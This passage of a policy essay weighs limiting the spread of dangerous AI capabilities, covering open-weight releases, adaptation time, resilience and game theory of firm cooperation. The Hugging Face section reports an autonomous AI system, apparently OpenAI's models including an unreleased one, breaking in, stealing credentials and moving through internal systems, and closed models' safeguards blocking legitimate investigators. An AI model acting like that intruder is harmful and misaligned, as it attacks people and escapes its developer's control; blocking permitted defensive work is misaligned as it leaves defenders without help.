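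Their plan covers chips, weights and safeguards. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that records who receives them and any resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and shut down if somebody had moved it to the wrong country. Companies would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider protection against a superpower's intelligence service implausible. They argue that publishing weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may well be worse than losing them to a rival state, because publication also gives the weights to terrorists. Companies would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get help that a new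 anonymous account could not.

They also propose an international rule against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This would be the easiest of their proposals for firms to adopt among themselves, because it specifies a capability and a forbidden act, and everybody would notice a breach.

### A delay instead of a permanent restriction

Toner agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a pathogen, that some people will try, and that society isn't ready for even one such attack. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to indefinitely prevent the capability from spreading. She compares this to trying to control ever-smaller amounts of uranium. As a fixed capability gets cheaper, the controls would become more invasive every year and also work less well.

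She has fewer objections to using the same tools on frontier AI. Export controls, for example, can reduce the number of actors able to assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that training a frontier model may take. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work if the danger came from the AI system itself, because societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

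She instead proposes using the adaptation buffer to prepare. Preparation can begin once people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Suppose a developer's tests in January give clear warning that its next model will be able to plan attacks on power grids. The model appears in June, and an open-weight model matches it in October. Defenders who start in January have nine months to prepare, rather than the four between the two releases. Holding back the open-weight release until December would give them eleven. A warning two months earlier would also give them eleven, without restricting anyone's access.

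Toner supports limited efforts to delay wide availability, and she values the existing pattern in which new frontier models stay private and open equivalents follow later. She also wants better forecasts. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in 2025, it reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun. A forecast gives defenders time, but a delay also lets trusted defenders use the finished model to find and repair flaws, as the security teams in Project Glasswing could.

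According to Toner, many people who call for non-proliferation say, when pressed, that they want something like a one- to two-year delay before new capabilities become openly available, so her disagreement with them is mostly about language. But that goal is ambitious, because the measured lag in hacking capabilities is four to seven months.

She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, or the repairs could take too long. She suggests measures such as training infrastructure operators and planning for recovery from large attacks, and adds that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

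### What people can do after a capability has spread

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to work out what such preparation should include. Once a capability is available, they say, it leads to harm in three steps: somebody uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Each step can fail. They call a measure "avoidance" if it makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, "defence" if it stops that use from causing the initial harm, and "remedy" if it reduces the damage afterwards.

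Their cyber example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. For avoidance, governments can agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at detecting intruders in important systems before an attack begins. For defence, operators can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and warn one another about attacks in progress. For remedy, hospitals can install backup power, and engineers can rehearse restarting the grid. Backup power helps whichever model the attackers used, as well as in storms, and hospitals don't need to know anything about AI to use it.

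Measures that Toner and others recommend fit the same steps for a biological attack, an example Bernardi and colleagues don't work through. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to produce a pathogen even with a model's help (avoidance). If somebody releases one anyway, stockpiled protective equipment can keep people from catching it (defence). Disease monitoring and factories that can quickly scale up vaccines or treatments can then stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic (remedy). The monitoring and factories take the longest to build, and they matter most if the first two steps fail.

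Restricting AI can interfere with legitimate uses, a problem these measures mostly avoid. A developer might remove virology from a model's knowledge to hinder bioterrorists, but that would also hinder students and scientists who study disease. Requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders adds a check for the few people who order DNA and leaves everyone else free to ask the model about viruses.

However, adaptation can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They therefore also recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model gradually. This is close to Toner's position, and it implies that limiting access is useful mainly to the extent that people use the extra time to adapt.

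### Resilience and the risks of emergency powers

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more suspicious of limits on access than Toner is, because they worry about what a government would have to do to enforce them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a measure extraordinary if it restricts an activity before harm has occurred, burdens people other than those who do the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger its justification should be. Enforcing non-proliferation seriously would mean restricting open-weight models and even paid access, and probably licensing each new release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask those who want such powers to specify what limits the powers would have.

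They draw on the history of encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The US government feared that criminals would use it, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that every product include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials rolled back these restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking. The government was right that criminals would use encryption, but it underestimated how much everyone else would need it.

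Their other comparison is with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unexpected inputs until something breaks. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anybody can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have better access to their own systems. This is good evidence that a free tool for finding flaws can help security overall. But a fuzzer typically finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to turn it into an attack. GLM-5.3 can also do much of that person's work, so attackers gain more from it than they did from fuzzers. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the early internet had a rough period when 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline.

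Kapoor and Narayanan call non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could break that barrier, and a society that had relied on it would have no other defenses ready. They want governments to invest in resilience instead, for example by searching for flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, paying experts who report them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their argument is strong against relying on limits alone, but much weaker against a short limit that gives people time to make repairs. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

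Their own plan is difficult because so many organisations have to carry it out. They admit that the US federal government has been bad at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience needs, but answer that it should improve, since it will need the same skills for the next dangerous technology. That may be right over ten years, but a firm deciding whether to publish a model next month has to consider whether hospitals are ready now.

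An agreement among firms would need no emergency powers, so part of this criticism would not apply to it. But it would still restrict access before any harm had occurred and burden people who had done nothing wrong. Those people would also have no vote over the firms, whereas they could vote out a government that denied them access.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. It had 25 signatories at first, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter didn't commit signatories to publishing their own best models, and OpenAI still keeps its best ones private.

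The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. But a company could give defenders who pass vetting access through a service, without publishing the weights. The case for publishing them therefore depends on defenders whom no company would vet in time, or who can't send their data to another company.

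The signatories also argue that open models are safer because outsiders can examine them. Anthropic's researchers, for example, didn't need Z.ai's permission to test the safeguards of GLM-5.3. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer for access, and serious faults may stay hidden. The signatories compare this to open-source software, where many people can find and repair flaws. The comparison holds for finding flaws but is weaker for repairing them. A company that uses open-source software wants to install the repaired version, but somebody who uses an open-weight model to attack hospitals doesn't want better safeguards and can keep the old copy.

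The argument about competition is stronger. Open-weight models let small companies build products without paying a frontier developer for every task. They also let customers keep their data on their own machines and change supplier more easily. Two days before the letter, more than 200 startups warned the US government that restrictions could leave a few AI giants with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. If three or four companies controlled every highly capable model, their mistakes and their decisions about whom to serve would affect everybody. A non-proliferation agreement would strengthen those companies' position even if they signed it purely for safety.

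Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on, and startups get the models free. Anthropic competes with those models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was not among the signatories and published its own position three days later.

In that statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated banning open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has. Open weights are irrelevant to that danger,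 since such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that wide access favours defenders. He thought it at least as likely to favour attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily available materials, while developing and delivering a defence would take years even if everything went well. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. The tests would have to be global, which he thought might be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

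The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it when the harm appears. With open weights, demonstrating the harm may take months, and by then people will have copies that the developer cannot withdraw. Testing before release is therefore much more valuable for open-weight models. But a test only measures what a model can do. Even if it shows that a model builds attacks on half of the software it is given, it does not show whether defenders would repair that software before attackers exploited it.

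### The Hugging Face investigation

A week before the letter, Hugging Face, one of its future signatories, reported needing an open-weight model in an emergency. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's systems by an autonomous AI system. The AI system used a malicious dataset to exploit weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, taking many thousands of separate actions in all.

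Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the attacker had done. It first tried closed models through their developers' paid services. Fortune (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2 and did in hours what would usually take days. It ran the model on its own hardware, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

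The case shows that safeguards can lock out a defender who urgently needs help, but not that publishing weights is the only remedy. Anthropic could vet security teams in advance and lift the relevant blocks for them, although the teams would still have to send Anthropic their logs. GLM-5.2 was also some months behind the best closed models, so a rule that restricted only the newest capabilities might not have affected this investigation. Although Hugging Face's business depends on open models, it wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

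Fortune reported that OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, so the attacker was not using an open-weight model after all. Vetting customers would have made no difference to the unreleased model, because it had no customers. A non-proliferation agreement does little to address a developer losing control of a model that has never left its own systems.

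### What attackers have done with open-weight models

The best-documented recent case of misuse began on 17 October 2026. Over 11 days, a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Its targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American firms in the defence, nuclear and semiconductor industries. CrowdStrike estimated that about 140 targets were compromised, though it had only moderate confidence in some of these cases, and confirmed that at nine the attackers went on to install malicious software and explore the network. It saw the group run more than 1,500 commands an hour, whereas a person typing them might manage 40.

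The group used a free program called ARTEX, which gives an AI model hacking tools, a shared record of discoveries and a way to divide an attack into tasks. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reported that the group ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, and also on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese throughout. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies are still circulating. A promise that covered only model weights would not have applied to ARTEX.

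This campaign shows that attackers find a model anyone can download good enough for large-scale espionage, but not that open weights made the campaign possible. Vapor Panda may have run DeepSeek on its own machines or used DeepSeek's online service, where the company could have monitored its requests and cut it off. The group could perhaps have done the same work with a closed model and more effort. Because DeepSeek's models were already public, an agreement signed in 2026 to restrict new frontier models would have come too late to stop the campaign.

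TeamT5, a research company in Taiwan, reported in August that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. Charles Li, its chief analyst, said in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly capable and has very weak safeguards. He said they also want Western models, but these take much more effort to misuse. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

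Attackers respond to price and safeguards, so making a model harder to misuse has some effect even when it can't stop a determined group. But the safeguards on closed models sometimes fail. The security firm TeamT5 found that one group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese company's systems, and another firm found a maker of hacking tools consulting ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether AI caused the doubling of attacks, because the groups that adopted it may have been growing anyway or may have had new orders from their government.

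In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The tools were common and the weaknesses they exploited were not new, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The resellers matter for any non-proliferation agreement because they give people whom a developer would refuse a way to get its models.

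The tools often looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the NCSC traced many of the weaknesses to years of neglected maintenance, and still considered basic security practices effective. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since a stronger password stops such an attack whichever model the attacker uses. But organisations had left these weaknesses unfixed despite warnings. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, because attackers can now find long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale.

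These reports all count attacks, but not the flaws that defenders found and repaired with the same open-weight models, so they can't establish which side has gained more. They also mostly concern spying and disruption. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on attacks that kill large numbers of people, and a few months of computer intrusions are weak evidence for or against that case.

### What evidence would change the answer?

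The sides disagree widely about how long a limit can last. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny terrorists dangerous models permanently, Toner hopes for a useful delay, and Kapoor and Narayanan think a few months may be the most anyone can get. The measured lags support the shorter estimates, at least for hacking. But those lags result from many developers deciding separately, and an agreement that included the leading Chinese developers might lengthen them. Toner's objection would be much weaker if the agreement kept open-weight models two years behind. But if a newcomer outside the agreement still caught up in four months, the signatories would be giving up sales for very little benefit.

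It would also help to know what defenders achieve during a delay. Suppose software makers had repaired 90% of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, and most users had installed the repairs, in the four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The delay would have been well worth having. If hospitals and water companies had installed almost none of the repairs, even a six-month delay would probably not have helped them much, and the money would be better spent on their security staff.

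How quickly defenders can act depends on more than technology. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that organisations can't use AI as freely as attackers do, because an automated defence might break the systems it is supposed to protect. The British government is funding work on this problem, including £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure. Regularly comparing how long operators take to fix flaws with how long attackers take to exploit them would show whether such spending is working. If operators became consistently faster than attackers, the case for limiting models that find flaws would mostly disappear.

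In biology, the best evidence would come from controlled trials, using harmless organisms, that compare novices helped by a model with novices who have only the internet. If both groups failed at the same laboratory steps, the obstacle would be practical skill, and screening DNA orders might be protection enough. If the novices with the model succeeded much more often, the case for keeping its weights private would be very strong, since no vaccine programme could be ready within a few months. Until such trials settle the matter, the fact that a virus can spread faster than a vaccine can be developed justifies a stricter limit on biological capabilities than on hacking.

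The sides also disagree about whom a limit would exclude in practice. Firms could help answer this by publishing how many legitimate applicants they turn away, how long approval takes, and how often they find attackers using resold accounts. Restricted access does little harm to defenders if a three-person security firm in Nairobi can get approval within a day and resellers struggle to stay in business. But if that firm waits for months while an attacker can buy a resold account the same afternoon, the limit hinders defenders more than attackers.

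## Why would competing firms agree to limit the spread, and what pulls them apart?

If only one firm restricts access to a dangerous model, it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, even if both firms would be better off holding back together. They therefore have a reason to agree on limits, but each may still be tempted to break the agreement to win customers from the other.

### Two firms with the same model

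Suppose two firms have each built a model that can break into software. Each can withhold its model, serving only vetted users, or release it to everyone. The table gives made-up scores for how good each outcome is for each firm, counting its profits, its reputation and any concern it has for public safety.

| | Firm B withholds | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
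| **Firm A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B withholds, A gets 3 by withholding and 4 by releasing, because it wins the customers B turns away. If B releases, A gets 1 by withholding and 2 by releasing. A does better by releasing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

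Trust alone isn't enough to keep firms to the agreement. If A thinks B will withhold with probability p, withholding is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p to A, and releasing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Releasing is worth 1 more whatever p is, so even a firm certain that its rival will keep the promise gains by breaking its own.

A penalty for releasing can change this. If it lowers the firm's payoff by 2, the firm gets 2 instead of 4 when it releases alone and 0 when both firms release, so withholding is better whatever the other firm does. Any penalty above 1 is enough, provided the firm expects to be caught.

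Repetition can also lead firms to withhold, because they face a similar choice with each new generation of models. Suppose A withholds until B releases, and from then on always releases. Let d be how much B values a payoff in the next generation compared with the same payoff now. Withholding forever is worth 3/(1 − d) to B. Releasing now is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d), since B gets 4 once and 2 in every later generation. Withholding is at least as good as releasing when d is 0.5 or more. A firm that expects to be around for many more generations can easily meet that condition, but one that is running out of money may not.

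A's threat to release its own model if B publishes is weaker than it looks, because A can't undo B's release and retaliating would spread the capability further. Once B has published, the threat can only help protect the next capability.

If lawsuits and angry customers reduced the payoff from releasing alone from 4 to 2.5, A would prefer to withhold if B withholds, but would still prefer to release if B releases. Withholding is better for A if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so evidence about B's intentions can be decisive. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI safety, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Withholding a model could be either, depending on how much a firm gains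 by releasing alone.

### When a disaster would hurt both firms

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without government involvement. The firms in their model choose how fast to develop AI rather than who may use it, but the model helps explain what makes firms keep to any such agreement.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), while safety advances at a fixed speed g in between. When the stronger firm's AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

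A firm that races instead of keeping level with safety goes faster by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one races, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress doesn't cancel any of the gain. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these increases in the growth rate are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the danger of racing, also expressed as a rate. If the danger is below 0.5, two firms that start level can't sustain a safe pace, because racing is too profitable. If it is above 1, racing all the time is no longer a firm's best response, even to a rival that never slows down. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable. Both firms would prefer restraint, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

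Restraint also becomes harder in this model when firms can hide their progress, since a firm that races in secret can build a lead before its rival responds.

The assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits is doubtful for non-proliferation. If criminals use a published model to shut down a hospital, the patients bear most of the harm and the developer may keep selling as before. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about losses to the rest of society. A pandemic or a collapse of the internet would probably ruin the developers too. Firms therefore have more reason to cooperate to limit the spread of capabilities that could cause such a disaster than of capabilities that mostly help thieves.

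### One defector among many

With ten developers, an agreement has many more ways to fail. If nine keep their weights private but the tenth publishes an equally capable model, anyone can download the capability. Amodei (2026) makes the related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build powerful AI, the danger depends on the safeguards each developer chooses and on whether it is willing, or required, to hold a model back.

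Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of withholding for a year. With three developers, the chance that all of them withhold is 0.9³, or 73%. With ten, it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For ten developers to match the 73% figure, each would need about a 97% chance of withholding.

Developers don't really decide independently. If all ten always followed the same outside assessment, and it came out against release 90% of the time, the chance that nobody released would be 90% instead of 35%. If they followed the assessment half the time and decided separately the other half, the chance would be about 62%.

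Developers' decisions can also be linked in a way that makes universal restraint less likely. When nine developers withhold their models, the tenth has more reason to release, because it would have the market for an open model to itself. In the extreme case, each developer is still 90% reliable, but their 10% chances of releasing never overlap, so exactly one of them always releases and the chance of universal restraint is zero.

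### The unilateralist's curse

None of this requires anyone to be greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. If any of them can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the result. For example, many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

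In their model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N people estimates it as V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative and each person has probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose publishing an AI model has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly publish 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

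Sharing information greatly reduces the risk if the developers' errors are independent. Five developers acting separately have a 58% chance of publishing the harmful model. If they follow a majority vote, the chance falls to 3%, and if they act on the average of their estimates, it falls to about 1%. But if all five rely on the same flawed test, they make the same mistake, and the chance is 16% however they vote, which is still much lower than 58%.

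Developers who can't talk to one another can each be more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because that person's decision matters only in that case. A developer about to publish what all its competitors have withheld should consider what they may have noticed that it missed. In one version of their model, four people do best if each acts only when they estimate the action's value to be above 1, rather than above zero.

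The curse also works in reverse. If any member can veto a release, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will withhold some models that would have done more good than harm. A majority vote avoids both problems. But a vote among the firms able to release a model leaves out everyone else the release would affect, including any firm that thought the capability too dangerous to build.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history is awkward for their argument, because many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession as a reason to reject their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push towards acting alone. The point about deference does not apply to AI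 developers, whose investors and customers reward them for being first, so if anything they are biased towards release.

### Five conditions for cooperation, applied to today's firms

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, then all at OpenAI, asked what would make AI companies more likely to cooperate on developing AI responsibly, which in their account includes delaying a release until the company has shown it is safe. They use a table like the one above, with letters instead of numbers. A firm gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

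p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Under this formula, the five factors that make cooperation more attractive are more trust (a higher p), more to gain from mutual cooperation (a higher a), less to lose from being the only one to cooperate (a higher b), less to gain from exploiting the other firm (a lower c), and a worse outcome if both defect (a lower d).

Trust among the leading American firms improved in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs set aside years of feuds to endorse a slower pace within nine hours. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the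 same. Askell and colleagues predict this kind of exchange, in which one firm's show of greater trust gives the other reason to return it. But the firms did not endorse limits on who gets their models, and a firm gives up much less by endorsing a slower pace than by turning away customers.

The firms could also gain from mutual restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Joint withholding could likewise give software makers time to make repairs without any AI firm losing customers to a rival. The firms could still compete on price and quality for vetted customers.

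A firm has a lot to lose if it alone withholds its best product. The Los Angeles Times described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its listing until at least the following year. Investors will notice if a company's best product is available only to a few hundred security teams while its rival sells to everyone. A chip shortage makes the loss smaller, but only while the shortage lasts.

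Firms gain more from exploiting a rival's restraint when they are close competitors, according to Askell and colleagues. OpenAI matched much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability within a month, and the overall lead among AI models has typically changed every few weeks. In such a close race, a firm could win many customers by being the only seller even briefly. But the advantage may not last, which makes it less tempting than a permanent lead. Askell and colleagues also warn that very rapid progress could make cooperation more like a single choice than a repeated one, leaving firms with much less reason to build a reputation for keeping promises.

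The fifth factor, a bad outcome if nobody cooperates, has probably changed most since 2019. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Amodei warned that a more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. But fear of losing control of a model gives a company more reason to develop it carefully than to turn down a paying customer who might be a criminal. Askell and colleagues also point out that liability can't make a company pay more than it has, so the company may ignore any harm beyond that amount.

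The five factors therefore favour an agreement among the leading closed developers more than they did in 2019, but mostly an agreement about how to build AI safely. They give less support to an agreement to withhold AI, because each firm is still strongly tempted to be the only seller, and most of the harm from misuse still falls on others.

### Why firms might be the right parties

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that an important way to make AI safer may come from inside the leading developers, because governments are so far removed from them. This argument is particularly strong for non-proliferation, because a developer holds the weights and runs the servers, so it can withhold a model the same day, while a government first needs the legal power to make it do so.

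Developers also know about a capability before anyone else. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before it told the public, and a regulator would have had to ask the company. Askell and colleagues note that regulators who can't assess a system's risks may be far too strict or too lenient. Firms can test one another's models, as Felstead recommends, and share what they find about dangerous abilities before deciding on a release.

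Few firms are at the frontier, so an agreement between them needs few signatures. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies now dominate the frontier. Two companies can reach an agreement in a week. By contrast, the governments of the United States and China both reacted badly to Amodei's proposal. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times accused the United States of seeking a technological monopoly. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety.

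There is a precedent in biology. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed among themselves to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar the following February could set safety guidelines. They kept to the moratorium. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* casts doubt on whether companies would behave like scientists, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

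Self-regulation seems to work better when a government stands behind it. Askell and colleagues compare an American chemical industry programme, Responsible Care, with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power plants. Experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can punish plants that ignore it.

Even people inside the industry don't want to rely on firms alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved. An agreement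 between firms to limit access also seems most sensible as a first step before government action, because it can start within days, while a law that also covers unwilling companies may take years.

### Who gains by staying out

A company whose business is publishing open weights could prefer a world in which every firm releases its models to one in which none does, in which case it does not face a prisoner's dilemma and has no reason to join an agreement to limit the spread. Publishing gets its model onto other people's computers and into their products, and makes the company known to customers and engineers who would otherwise never have tried it. A little-known developer may remain unknown to them if it withholds its best model.

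The other firms could pay an open-weight developer to join. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5 to a closed developer and 1 to an open-weight one, while open publication is worth 2 to each. Restraint creates a total of 6 instead of 4, so the closed developer could transfer 2 to the open-weight one and leave both with 3. The payment might be computing power or a licence to sell the closed model. However, competition authorities look very closely at payments to a competitor to keep its product off the market.

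Firms outside the agreement also gain from the members' restraint. While OpenAI and Anthropic turn away unvetted customers, an outside firm can serve those customers without being cheaper or better. As more firms join, more of these customers are left for the firms that stay out.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar problem in a model of AI races from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the firm or country behind it races to catch up. In another, both would rather pause but each fears the other will take advantage. In the model, the one behind stops racing when it comes to believe a catastrophe would hurt it more, not when it has fewer chips. If the same is true of publishing model weights, the way to get Z.ai or DeepSeek to join an agreement is to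 convince them that an attack using their models would harm them too. Sharing evidence of such attacks might do more to persuade them than another export control.

Critics suspect that the member firms would support a limit out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals, which include regulation, would protect established companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. It also suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

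Askell and colleagues give a good reason to take such suspicions seriously. Two companies in a price war are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if they agreed to keep prices high, but their customers would be worse off. Mutual restraint isn't necessarily good for the public just because firms would benefit from it.

An agreement that keeps terrorists from getting a model that could help them build a biological weapon is useful even if the firms also wanted less competition. An agreement's terms are better evidence than the firms' motives of whether it would shut out rivals. A permanent promise not to work with anyone who publishes model weights would be a very good way to exclude them. It would be much harder to do so with a narrow promise that covers the members' own most profitable models, expires on a fixed date and lets any newcomer join on equal terms.

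### What an agreement can do without everyone

An agreement that only some developers sign can still make it more likely that nobody releases. In the example with ten developers, suppose that three sign and are then certain to withhold, while the other seven each still have a 90% chance of withholding. The chance that nobody releases rises from 35% to 48%. If eight sign, it rises to 81%. But if one outsider is certain to release, the chance is zero, however many others sign. The members should therefore worry most about the outsider that is closest to matching them and most eager to release.

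When an outsider is certain to publish a capability, the members can only delay its spread. If they promise to withhold it for nine months and an outsider publishes an equivalent model after four, the capability stays restricted for four months at most. The agreement itself adds less than that, because members would have waited for some of that time anyway. If the least patient member would have released after one month, the agreement adds three months. If no member would have released before the outsider, it adds nothing.

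The agreement can also change how far outsiders lag behind. If every member restricts access, outsiders can no longer train on the answers of the members' models, and some will take longer to catch up. But an outsider that picks up the customers the members turn away will have more money to spend on catching up.

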